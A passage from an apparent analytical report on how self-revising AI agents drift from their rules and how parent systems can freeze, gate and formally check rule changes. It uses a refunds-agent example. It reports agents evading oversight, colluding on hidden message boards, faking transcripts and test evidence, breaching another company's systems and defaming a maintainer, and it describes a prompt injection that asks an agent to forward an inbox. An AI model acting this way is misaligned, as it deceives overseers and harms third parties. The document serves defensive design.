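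On the board, though, the agents developed something like rules of their own. They used shared commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. METR randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent, and it suggests that agents may have treated such requests as instructions. OpenAI's own list of causes, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, includes "agents adopting goals from one another".

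Conventions that guide many agents for several days work as rules, even if no parent system set them. This part of the incident therefore resembles drift, although the new conventions supplemented OpenAI's rules rather than replacing them.

The behaviour also returned after OpenAI removed its visible traces. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software that hosted an earlier board, which erased the messages. It let evaluations restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up new boards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reports that OpenAI staff traced the breach back to 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model.

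The return has two plausible explanations. Training may have given the models a lasting tendency to seek each other out, which would be drift in the model itself. Or agents with impossible tasks and a shared service may have had the same idea again. The founder of the main July board did not know that another board already existed, which fits either explanation. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the first question remains open for the model's weights.

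### An agent with an editable "soul"

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected it, and a post of about 1,100 words attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which also ran the agents that visited Moltbook. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous operator later came forward and called the project a "social experiment".

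Shambaugh published the operator's statement and the agent's basic instruction file in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file, SOUL.md, ended with "This file is yours to evolve" and asked the agent to update it and tell the user about any change. Two of its headings were "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator did not know when either line was added or changed.

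This case is the strongest candidate for rule drift, because a revised standing rule may have helped cause the harm. But it is unclear who revised it. Misspelled lines in the rules file, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", suggest a human author, while many others read like AI writing. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a person wrote it. The 75% covers both a rules file that the operator wrote and one that the agent edited. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two but does not divide the figure, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of drift.

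These odds are also the judgement of one person, who was the target. Nobody has verified the operator's account, and there are no activity logs beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub.

It is equally unclear whether the operator knew of any edits. The operator said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. Shambaugh treats the request to report changes as some evidence that the operator wrote the file, presumably because the operator did not mention receiving any such reports. This evidence is weak, because the agent could edit the file containing the request and could also ignore the request.

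Any change to the file would have persisted, because the agent read the file at the start of each session. The operator switched between models from several providers, so a new line could have guided one model after another. When the agent reported complaints about the post, the operator told it to "act more professional" and kept it running. The agent published an apology and attacked nobody else, and nothing indicates that other agents copied the file. This incident is best classed as possible drift. A dated history of edits, kept where the agent could not alter it, would probably have shown whether drift occurred.

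### When a parent has the wrong picture

In each of these incidents, somebody was nominally in charge of the agents. Accident analysis helps explain how a person or program in that position can fail without being careless.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety-critical industries to AI. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats a system as a structure of controllers, each keeping a process within safe limits. A safety problem arises when control fails, which can happen even if every component does what its designers intended. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure for finding such failures in advance.

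A controller receives information about a process through sensors and acts to change that process. It chooses actions using a process model, which is its picture of how the process works and what state it is in. If the model is wrong, the controller can reason correctly and still give a harmful order.

In the refunds case, the analysis would run as follows:

1. Name the loss and the hazard. The loss is money that the shop did not owe. The hazard is that the refunds agent can pay more than $100 for one return without a person's approval.
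2. Map who controls whom: the managers, the coordinating agent and the refunds agent, with the orders and reports that pass between them.
3. Look for orders that could create the hazard, such as permission to issue one refund per item.
4. Work out why a controller might give that order. The coordinating agent knows the $100 limit, but its process model treats each payment as a separate return.

Failing to give an order can be just as harmful. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. That decision may have been reasonable given what they knew that day, but the attack two weeks later suggests that they underestimated the risk from the agents. Erasing the board in July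 would have been enough only if the behaviour had depended on the old messages.

The agents were also wrong about how their parent checked them. They assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI ran no such check. This mistake led them to put a great deal of work into altering the transcripts, which a parent needs to understand its agents. METR found faked records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all in small tests.

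Rule drift makes the parent's process model go out of date, because each revision the parent misses changes the subsystem but not the model. A coordinating agent whose model of the refunds agent was accurate in January could be badly wrong about it by March without making any new reasoning error. This application to drift goes further than Barrett and colleagues, who concentrate on a simple control system in operation and say that they have not fully addressed multiple agents or systems that modify themselves.

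### What makes drift severe

A subsystem can drift a long way and do little harm. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. The shop's managers might no longer control who receives refunds but still control the total, because the payment system caps refunds at $2,000 a day. The paper also cites a proposal to judge loss of control by its severity and persistence. Four conditions make drift more severe, more persistent or both.

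Wide permissions let a single bad rule do more damage. A refunds agent with the same mistaken lesson about generosity could do far more harm if it could also change bank details or pay suppliers. Limits on an agent can also protect its operator without protecting other people. The operator of MJ Rathbun ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data safe. But the agent could still publish on the open internet, so Shambaugh had no such protection.

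Running many copies of an agent multiplies the effect of drift, particularly when the copies share a model or an instruction file. If 500 shops use the same refunds agent, each with a daily limit of $2,000, one bad update could cost up to $1 million a day while every copy stays within its limit. Copies can also influence each other. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on the same internal model. After one agent confirmed a way into the company's systems, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% in less than a day.

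The third condition is that revisions arrive faster than the parent can review them. The Hugging Face investigation gives a sense of the scale, although its reviewers read messages rather than rule changes. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At one minute each, a person would need almost 1,170 hours, or about 29 working weeks, to review them, not counting the far longer transcripts.

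METR's three investigators had six days on site, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents. These reviewers made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Adding AI reviewers can therefore speed up review without giving the parent system a reliable account of what happened.

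Drift could last longest where AI systems help develop other AI systems. A mistaken rule in a research agent may affect the training data, tests or code that engineers use to build the next model, and restoring the agent's old instructions would not repair that model.

### Would an AI parent restrain itself?

If AI systems create more of their own subsystems, they will face the same control problem that people face now. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this problem could make a highly capable AI cautious. He starts from a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over all the world's resources to do so. He then asks whether such an AI would create a second AI to gather power on its behalf.

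In his model, a stronger agent can take everything that a weaker one has. The creator of a new AI faces a control problem if three conditions hold:

1. The new AI has different interests from its creator.
2. It wants more resources than the creator and all weaker agents hold between them.
3. It is stronger than its creator.

Gans assumes that the paperclip AI starts with no power and can improve itself only by activating separate, specialised AIs. If it activates a power-seeking AI, that AI takes all the resources and the paperclip AI can make no paperclips. If it doesn't, it keeps some resources and can make some paperclips, so it chooses not to. It will still activate research AIs, because they gain no power over it and would decline to create power-seekers for the same reason.

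The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumption about separate AIs fits nested AI systems poorly. An agent that edits its own instructions or memory gains abilities without activating a rival. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if a single AI can improve while holding itself to its original goal, but he leaves open whether an AI could do this.

Gans also doubts that an AI could remove the conflict of interest by giving its offspring exactly the right goal, because a power-seeking AI could never be sure that its job was finished and would keep gathering power in case it needed more. This worry is reasonable for an AI built to seek power, but less convincing for copies that already share an aim. In the Hugging Face incident, the founder of the main board readily handed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Some agents risked failing their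 own tasks to get information for the others.

This does not refute Gans, whose model assumes an AI that understands all the consequences of creating another. Current agents lack that foresight, as OpenAI's model showed when it gave a second session unnecessary permissions. The line between research and power is also less clear than in Gans's model. The Hugging Face agents gained access to another company's systems while looking for information about a scorer.

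Drift is a further problem because Gans's AI decides only once, when it activates the subsystem. A research AI may be harmless at that point and revise its rules later, so the parent would have to keep checking that its original reason for trusting the subsystem still held.

Even a parent that did so would be protecting its own goal, which may differ from the goals of the people above it. A coordinating agent that managers judge by customer ratings has little reason to refuse a refunds agent's overpayments, since they raise its ratings and the shop pays for them.

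## Deciding which rules may change and who may change them

The coordinating agent gains from overpayments, so the shop's managers can't let it make every decision about refund rules. They need to decide in advance which rules may change and who may approve each kind of change.

### Finding the rules

The managers should begin by listing every place that holds something the refunds agent acts on repeatedly.

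| Place | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions | "Ask for a photo of damaged goods" |
| Memory | A note that early refunds earn good ratings |
| Skills (packages of instructions and scripts for one kind of job) | A procedure for judging damage claims |
| Tools | The program that looks up purchase records, including what it counts as a match |
| Permissions | The payment account's ceiling of $2,000 a day |
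| Tests and scores | The definition of a complaint |
| The model | A habit of closing cases quickly, learned in training |

For each place where rules are stored, the managers should list every account that can write there. The list may be longer than they expect, because many agents have a general tool for editing files. If the handling rules, the tests and the record of approvals are in one folder, an agent that can edit its notes can probably edit all of them. The managers can control changes to the model itself only by restricting who may retrain it and by testing its behaviour afterwards.

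Some rules exist in more than one place. The $100 limit is in the refunds agent's instructions, and the payment system can also enforce it. Enforcement by the payment system matters more because it still works if the agent forgets or misreads its instructions. But the limit has to apply to the right amount. A payment system that checks each payment separately would still have let through the three $80 refunds for jackets.

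### Three classes of rule

*Nestology* divides a system's rules into core rules and details. Three classes are easier for a designer to work with: frozen rules, which no subsystem may change; rules a subsystem may change with approval; and rules it may change freely. A rule's class should depend on how much harm a wrong version could do, whether the parent could undo that harm, and whether a test would reveal the error.

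The harm depends partly on how long a mistake lasts. A bad rule about photos could cost the shop up to $2,000 a day, or $14,000 if someone checks only once a week. The daily limit caps the loss from mistakes in all the other rules, so the case for freezing it is the strongest.

A parent may be able to undo less than expected. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) calls an effect reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot without outside help. By that standard, an edit to the refund rules is reversible, but the payments that follow from it are not. The managers should therefore judge a rule by what the agent does under it.

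Tests can detect some errors much better than others. Replaying old claims would show that a new photo rule lets false claims through, if somebody knows which ones were false. Other properties have no complete test. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is about a gatekeeper that must decide, before a program runs, whether it will ever perform a forbidden operation. No finite set of rules can identify all the safe programs, so a gatekeeper that never admits an unsafe one will also refuse some safe ones. The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by writing rules about single payments. It can easily check whether a payment has a purchase record, but to establish that a program will never pay without one, it would have to reason about everything the program might do.

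The managers should freeze a rule if an error could do serious harm that they couldn't undo or wouldn't notice in time. For the refunds agent, the result might look like this:

| Class | Rules | Who may change them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | $100 without a person's approval; $2,000 a day; a purchase record for each refund; one order counts as one refund; the agent's permissions; the tests, the gate and the approval record; this table | The managers |
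| Changeable on approval | Ask for a photo of damaged goods; refund only customers who ask; lasting notes in memory; skills and tools | The refunds agent proposes, and the coordinating agent or a manager decides |
| Freely changeable | Which message to answer first; how to word a reply; notes that expire at the end of the day | The refunds agent |

The gate is the check that a revision must pass before it takes effect.

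"One order counts as one refund" was previously a handling rule that the coordinating agent could change. It should be frozen because the $100 limit depends on it. Any other definition that a frozen rule uses should also be frozen.

Notes in memory are harder to classify, because sending every one for approval would be slow. An expiry date is a workable compromise. The refunds agent can write notes without approval, but it must submit any that are to be kept beyond the day. A bad note could still cost up to $2,000 before it expired.

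For rules in the middle class, the managers can let the coordinating agent decide on revisions that leave the total paid out about the same. A manager should decide on revisions that would lead to more or larger refunds, since the coordinating agent benefits from them.

### Separating proposals from approval

Even an agent that usually proposes good revisions should have no write access to the tests, the gate, the approval record or its own permissions. If the refunds agent could edit the tests, it could delete the case of the three jackets. Editing the gate would let it pass a revision without testing it. If it could edit the approval record, it could add an approval that nobody gave, and an investigator might never find out who made the decision. If it could change its own permissions, it could give itself access to the other three.

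*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that an AI system should hold only the permissions its current task requires, and that the surrounding system should detect and revoke any excess before the AI can use it. The refunds agent, for example, would be permitted to send money only to the card used for the purchase.

AI agents have falsified records. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that checks the work of AI agents as they build software. During its construction, an agent submitted evidence that features had passed tests it had never run. Gorinevski lists 78 incidents of fabricated evidence and attributes this to agents working for speed. Agents no longer write the evidence themselves. Instead, a single command runs the tests, computes a digital fingerprint of the test files on the server and submits the result. This prevents an agent from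 claiming a test that never ran, but it can't show that the test was a good one.

Proposing a change must also be separate from making it. If the refunds agent changed a rule first and the coordinating agent reviewed it later, the refunds agent would pay refunds under an unreviewed rule in the meantime. A separate proposal also leaves a record of what the coordinating agent refused. The managers could see, for instance, that the refunds agent had asked four times for the same exception.

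*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) uses file permissions to enforce this separation in AI research. One agent produces research results, and a second agent from a different vendor audits them against a rulebook that a person wrote. The research agent has no write access to the rulebook or the audit reports, and the auditor has none to the research. Both agents can propose new rules, but only the person can adopt them. The person must also supply the grounds for disputing an audit finding, so that the research agent cannot persuade the auditor to withdraw it.

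File permissions do not cover every way a rule change can escape the auditor. A second version of the system added a conversational front end, so a component had to decide whether each message changed the work, changed the rules or asked a question. If it misclassified a rule change, the auditor might not see it. Dong and Chen therefore require a record of each decision, so that a person can find and reverse a mistake.

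The refunds agent has the same power whenever it decides whether a lesson is a note or a proposed rule, as it did with the lesson about early refunds. Expiry dates for notes remove much of this discretion, because a lesson then lasts only if the agent submits it as a proposed rule.

### Skills that stay fixed during a session

Metere works out how a parent could apply this separation to skills. Each skill has a manifest, a description that lists the actions the skill needs (such as reading certain files or making payments) and how thoroughly someone has verified it. There are four levels:

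1. Unverified: nobody has vouched for the skill's behaviour.
2. Declared: a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its listed actions.
3. Tested: the skill has also passed trials in which several agents have instructions that push them towards destructive actions.
4. Formal: a program has checked a proof that the skill stays within its listed actions. Metere calls this level aspirational.

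Before the agent's software reads any outside input, it checks each skill's signature and whether the signer has the authority to vouch for the skill's level. It then locks the set of skills until the session ends. If the agent tries to edit a skill, the software treats the attempt as an irreversible action and sends it for approval. It logs every attempt, approved or not, with fingerprints of the text before and after the edit. An approved edit creates a new skill, which someone must verify before the next session.

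Suppose the refunds agent has a tested skill for damage claims and proposes dropping the photo requirement for claims up to $20. It keeps using the old version for the rest of the day. If a manager approves the edit, the new version needs its own tests before the next day's session. Without this arrangement, an untested version could be labeled "tested".

The levels also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. An agent needs approval for every irreversible action when it uses an unverified skill, but with a tested skill it can take the irreversible actions listed in the manifest without asking each time. Metere argues that people who must approve everything soon approve without reading. The levels are fixed steps because an agent might argue its way up a sliding scale of trust a little at a time.

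Metere's experiments tested a check that compares the log of approved actions with what actually changed, so they provide little evidence about the ban on edits. The check found every fault in 21,600 simulated runs with a planted fault and raised no false alarms in 5,400 clean runs. This was expected, since the faults were of the four kinds that the check catches by definition. The check compares only the type of action and its target, so it would find nothing wrong if a manager approved a $40 refund to a customer and the agent paid that customer $90.

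In *NOVA* (2026), agents redesign product-recommendation models under a general rule base that similarly stays the same throughout a task. Rules that come from confirmed errors apply for the rest of that task, and may join the general base afterwards if they prove reusable. An agent can therefore act on a lesson immediately without passing it on to later agents unchecked. Dong and Chen also let changes to the rulebook take effect only between audits.

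All these designs depend on sessions being a sensible length. If a session lasts weeks, a useful correction may have to wait that long. If it lasts ten minutes, an agent can submit so many revisions in a day that the approver can't keep up.

### Rules about changing rules

The table of classes is itself a rule. If the refunds agent could move the $100 limit into the middle class, it could then ask the coordinating agent to raise the limit.

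Constitutions raise the same problem. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, asked whether a constitution's amendment clause can authorise a change to itself. Suppose the clause requires a two-thirds vote for any amendment, and legislators use it to replace it with one that requires three-quarters. The new clause gets its validity from the old one but is inconsistent with it. If the clause can't be used on itself, and there is no higher rule, nobody can lawfully change it. Suber therefore sees a choice between a paradox and an immutable rule.

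The legal philosopher Alf Ross held that the contradiction in self-amendment makes it invalid. His solution, which Suber discusses in the chapter *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, was an invisible and immutable amendment clause. Suber agrees that there is a contradiction but disagrees that it makes self-amendment invalid. Self-amendment has happened often, and lawyers don't find it controversial. Suber concludes that law can tolerate paradox but not immutability, and that even a rule declaring itself unchangeable can be changed.

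Unlike a people, who can stop accepting a constitutional rule, a refunds agent can't raise a limit in a payment system it can't edit. Freezing a rule can therefore stop a subsystem from changing it. Suber's conclusion applies better to the managers, who can always replace the software. "Frozen" should mean that no subsystem can change the rule, and the managers should have a written procedure for changing it. The paradox causes little trouble in that procedure, because the old gate checks the new one and keeps running until the new one takes over.

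Suber also invented a game, *Nomic*, in which changing the rules is a move. It begins with 16 "immutable" rules and 13 "mutable" ones. To change an immutable rule, players must first vote unanimously for a proposal that explicitly makes it mutable. They can then amend it like any other mutable rule.

When two rules conflict, the immutable one prevails. Suber considers this as important as the difficulty of amendment, because players could otherwise defeat a protected rule by passing an ordinary one that contradicts it. The refunds agent got round the $100 limit by switching to one refund per item, which changed what counted as a refund. An order of priority wouldn't have stopped this, because the new rule did not openly conflict with the limit. Constitutions can also change through shifts in meaning, which Suber covers in a chapter on "amendment by interpretation".

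*Nomic* is a poor model for a parent system in two respects. First, its players can eventually change any rule. They may even repeal the rule that they must obey the rules, and if they do, Suber writes, "they deserve what they get". The shop's customers wouldn't deserve the results of a bad change to the refunds agent's rules, because they have no vote on those rules. Second, requiring unanimity protects the players because they are rivals. A unanimous vote among five copies of one model would be much weaker protection, since they may all make the same mistake.

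### Putting rule changes through the same gate

Gorinevski's Nidus keeps a project's rules in the same file as its requirements and designs. Every change must pass through a single checking program, which applies the rules to the file as it would stand after the change. If the new version satisfies all the rules, the program saves it. Otherwise, it refuses the change and tells the agent that proposed it which rules the change broke. Some rules are flagged "immutable", and the program is meant to refuse any change that removes or weakens them.

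In a short trial, Gorinevski added a flagged rule, proposed a change that broke it, and then tried to remove the rule. Nidus accepted the rule and blocked the other two changes. In a larger trial, Gorinevski tried to remove 49 items from a test copy, one at a time. Nidus blocked 32 of the removals, including all 11 that would have deleted links between requirements and designs. It allowed all ten removals of rules, but the test copy lacked the flag that Gorinevski says protects rules in the working version.

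The gate allowed the rules to be removed because a file with one rule fewer can still satisfy all the remaining rules. The gate therefore also needs a rule against removing rules. Weakened rules are a harder problem, which the short trial didn't include. A program can easily detect that the photo requirement has disappeared, but it may not detect that a new definition of "damaged" makes the requirement apply to almost nothing.

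Nidus also prevents the total number of rules from falling, which makes it harder to empty the file. But an agent could still replace an unflagged rule with a trivial one, because the count doesn't measure how strict the rules are.

All the evidence comes from Gorinevski's own organisation, and a patent application covers the mechanism. The flag is still a useful idea, and another team could easily test it by repeating the removals with the flag in place.

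### What still has to be trusted

No gate can check everything it relies on. Gorinevski assumes that nobody has tampered with the checking program, that the software that runs the tests reports the true results, and that the people who write shared rule libraries mean well. A malicious writer could weaken the rules in every project that uses their library. The shop would similarly have to trust at least the payment system, the gate, the managers and anyone who has their passwords.

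A gate can already be faulty when the managers freeze it. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a software release gate that passed based on checks it had never run. Dong and Chen had an agent from another vendor examine their code and found a similar fault, a check on the rulebook that could never have raised an alarm. Denying agents access to these gates would not have repaired them.

Simple trials can catch many such faults. *Silent Success* collects nine cases in which people relied on evidence that was weaker than it looked. A single query, command or comparison could have resolved seven of them. Before freezing the gate, the managers could submit a revision it should refuse, such as one refund per item, and check whether it does. They would need to repeat this test after any change to the software around the gate.

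### Approving a range of changes in advance

Reviewing each change separately takes time and can miss the combined effect of several. As an alternative, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

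The current guidance is the August 2025 edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable. Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), which covers the previous edition, lists three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Changes outside the authorised plan still need FDA review.

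A similar plan for the photo requirement might read:

| Part of the plan | Photo requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Planned change | The coordinating agent may exempt small claims from the photo requirement, up to a maximum of $40 |
| Method | Replay 500 past claims with known outcomes; refuse the change if the shop would pay more than five extra false claims; begin the new version at the start of a session |
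| Impact | At $40 each, the agent could pay 50 false claims a day before it reached the $2,000 limit |

Under this plan, the coordinating agent could approve the refunds agent's first two requests, for $20 and $40, if the tests went well. The request for $60 would go to the managers, who would see that it exceeded the maximum they had chosen. The managers would also have to lock the plan itself against changes, because a subsystem that could loosen it would no longer need approval to change its other rules.

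The comparison with medical devices has limits. The FDA doesn't earn more when it approves a change, whereas the coordinating agent might. Manufacturers have also been slow to use the plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research covering 2023 to 2025 in which most makers of AI devices did not have one. The plans may take too much work, or manufacturers may find it hard to predict which changes they'll need. The second explanation would be more worrying for self-revising agents, because many of their useful revisions respond to failures that nobody predicted.

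### The cost of freezing too much

Frozen rules can become outdated. Suppose the shop's $80 jackets go up to $110. Every jacket refund now exceeds the $100 limit and needs a person's approval, so the staff who used to get 20 requests a day get 300. They begin to approve them without reading them, the habit Metere warns about. The limit is unchanged, but it no longer ensures that a person considers each large refund.

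Before change control plans, many updates to AI software in medical devices needed a new submission, which slowed their release, according to the device developer StarFish Medical. The delay can itself be harmful if the old version makes mistakes that the new one would correct.

Agents may also look for ways around a rule that stops them from finishing their work, as many of those that attacked Hugging Face did. In Gorinevski's project, an agent designing computer chips kept skipping the checks required before an expensive step, and wasted $100–150 each time the step failed. Gorinevski then made the system reject work that lacked evidence from those checks. This blocked one shortcut, but an agent under the same pressure may find another. For example, the refunds agent might start offering store credit if the managers' limits mention only refunds.

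A lack of changes is weak evidence that the frozen rules are working. Suber points out that people may leave a constitutional clause alone even though they want to change it, if the amendment procedure is too difficult. The managers should set a date to review each frozen rule and count the requests that each one blocks. When Dong and Chen used their own system, 25 of 39 audit findings cited the same rule, which suggested where to add an automatic check.

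A high count can mean that a rule is outdated or that it is working as intended. To find out which, the managers could read 30 of the refund requests that went to a person because they exceeded the $100 limit. If nearly all of them are valid claims for a $110 jacket, the limit is probably too low.

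## Keeping revised rules within the parent's limits

Freezing the $100 limit stops the refunds agent from editing it, but the agent can still propose a handling rule that permits something the limit forbids. The conflict may be hard to see in the wording, so a reviewer needs to compare what the two sets of rules allow. If both sets are machine-readable, software can make the comparison for every possible refund.

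### Containment applies to actions

Let A(P) be the set of actions that a set of rules P permits. A subsystem's rules satisfy containment if

A(subsystem's rules) ⊆ A(parent's limits).

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The managers' limits must allow everything the refunds agent's rules allow. The relation holds through any number of levels. If the refunds agent's rules are within the coordinating agent's limits, and those limits are within the managers', then the refunds agent's rules are also within the managers' limits.

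*Nestology* has a similar condition, but it compares the rules themselves. Zhao requires a subsystem's rules to be a "constricted subset" of its parent's, so each of the subsystem's rules must also be one of the parent's. This works for lists of permissions but fails for prohibitions:

| Parent's rules | Subsystem's rules | Subset of the parent's rules? | Within the parent's limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
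| Allow refunds; allow store credit (anything unlisted is forbidden) | Allow refunds (anything unlisted is forbidden) | Yes | Yes |
| Forbid unapproved refunds above $100; forbid refunds without a purchase record | Forbid unapproved refunds above $100 | Yes | No |
| Forbid unapproved refunds above $100 | Forbid unapproved refunds above $80 | No | Yes |

In the second row, the subsystem has fewer rules than its parent and more freedom, because it may now pay refunds without a purchase record. The third row shows the opposite mistake, where a change that should be harmless fails Zhao's condition. The subsystem has made a limit stricter, but its $80 rule is not one of the parent's rules.

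Zhao's own robot does not clearly meet the condition either. The model that plans movements has rules about physical contact and about combining sensor data, and neither appears among Zhao's examples of rules for the language model above it. The word "constricted" suggests that Zhao was thinking of permissions. The condition works if it compares permitted actions instead of rules.

Rules that permit nothing satisfy any limit, so a refunds agent that turned every customer away would pass the containment check. The check protects the shop's money, but managers cannot use it to find out whether the agent still pays valid claims.

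### Asking a solver for a counterexample

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen et al., 2024) describes a language for writing access rules, which Amazon Web Services uses in its products. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids certain requests. A request succeeds only if at least one "permit" policy applies to it and no "forbid" policy does. Deleting a "permit" can therefore only narrow what the rules allow, while deleting a "forbid" can only widen it.

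The containment check has three steps:

1. Translate the parent's limit and the revised rules into two logical formulas, each of which is true for exactly the requests that those rules allow.
2. Give both formulas to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Ask it for a request that the revised rules allow and the limit forbids.
3. If the solver finds one, refuse the revision and return the request as a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, the revision is within the limit.

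Cutler and colleagues left general loops out of Cedar and designed the translation so that a solver can always answer such questions. In their experiments, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. In one of their examples, a programmer rewrites a rule that stops interns from creating to-do lists, and the new version accidentally stops interns from seeing the lists they already own. Checking whether the two versions are equivalent produces a specific intern and request that only the old version allows.

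A solver covers cases that nobody thought to test. *AutoCedar* (2026) notes that testing compares policies only on a finite set of requests. It describes a system in which a language model writes Cedar policies. The system derives its target from reviewed material and fixes that target before the model writes anything. The managers should likewise fix their limits before they see the refunds agent's proposal, so that the proposal cannot influence those limits.

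The answer is reliable only if the translation into formulas is correct. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that small mistakes in the formulas can silently invalidate an analysis and are hard to catch by testing. Cedar's developers therefore have to prove each new analysis correct.

Rules can also fail when they run. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during a decision. If that policy was a prohibition, a forbidden request may succeed. Cedar's validator finds most such errors beforehand by comparing policies with a description of the application's data, so the shop should run it before the containment check.

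### A refund revision and its counterexample

Suppose the refunds agent's current rule lets it pay up to $90 per refund, including return postage, if there is a purchase record. Customers complain that postage uses up part of the allowance, so the agent proposes refunding up to $90 for the goods plus up to $15 for postage. A busy reviewer might approve the change because each figure is under $100, even though the total could reach $105.

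The managers' limit and the proposed rule translate as follows:

| Rules | Condition for paying |
| --- | --- |
| Managers' limit | There is a purchase record, and either goods + postage ≤ $100 or a person has approved the refund |
| Proposed rule | There is a purchase record, goods ≤ $90 and postage ≤ $15 |

The solver looks for a refund that meets the second condition but not the first. The proposed rule requires a purchase record, so the refund can only break the limit through its amount. The search therefore comes down to

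goods ≤ 90, postage ≤ 15, goods + postage > 100, and no approval.

One solution is a $105 refund that no person has approved, with $90 for the goods and $15 for postage. The gate refuses the revision and sends the agent this example as the reason.

The agent can repair its proposal by adding the condition goods + postage ≤ 100. The solver would then have to find a total that is both at most 100 and above 100. None exists, so the repaired rule is within the limit.

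Replaying past claims might have missed the problem. The original proposal would have passed on every old claim if none of those that met its conditions had come to more than $100 with postage. The solver found the fault because it checked refunds that had not happened yet.

### Comparing a revision with the current rules

The repaired rule is within the managers' limit, but it allows refunds of up to $100, while the old rule stopped at $90. The managers may want to know about such a change, so the gate also needs to compare the revision with the rules now in force.

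AWS offers this comparison for the policies that control access to its cloud services. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* describes a check that compares an updated policy with the existing one, returning PASS if the update allows no new access and FAIL if it might allow some. The check may therefore sometimes stop a harmless update. AWS also shows how to run it automatically whenever a programmer proposes a change, along with a second check for particular dangerous permissions, such as the power to switch off logging. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes the check as optional for someone who edits a policy by hand, but a parent system should not let a subsystem skip it.

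*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) applies the same idea to agents built on language models. Progent keeps a list of the tool calls an agent may make and blocks everything else. A language model writes the first version of the list from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A solver compares each update with the current list. If the update allows nothing new, Progent applies it at once. An update that allows even one new call needs approval, even if it also removes many old ones.

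In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email. The first list allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request for a summary of recent Slack messages, so the next update adds three tools and requires approval. A later update restricts Slack messages to the user's own account, and Progent applies it automatically. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this leads the model to propose permission to send email, the proposal still counts as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

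Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions of this kind. With Progent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On ASB, a second set of tests, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

These figures are weak evidence about the solver, though, because the researchers had set the approver to accept every expansion, to simulate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the lists that the model wrote. The first list, with no updates, cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing all expansions did slightly better than accepting them all, and careful human review brought the rate to zero.

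Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval, few enough for a person to read. The share could be higher for a refunds agent whose revisions would mostly give it more freedom.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on a language model to ignore malicious instructions while updating the rules, since a fooled model might loosen them. The solver check answers much of this criticism, because a fooled model can still propose looser rules but can't put them into effect unless the approver agrees.

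Comparing each revision only with the previous version is safe as long as the rules keep getting narrower, because each version is then within all the earlier ones. But after an approved expansion, the next comparison starts from the wider rules, so the photo requirement could still disappear in five approved steps. The gate should therefore refuse anything outside the fixed limits and ask for approval of anything new within them.

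Shi and colleagues call narrowing safe because it only removes permissions. That makes it safe against attacks, but it can still harm customers, for example by stopping refunds for faulty goods. The shop should test such a revision before accepting it, even though it passes the solver's check.

### Checking each action

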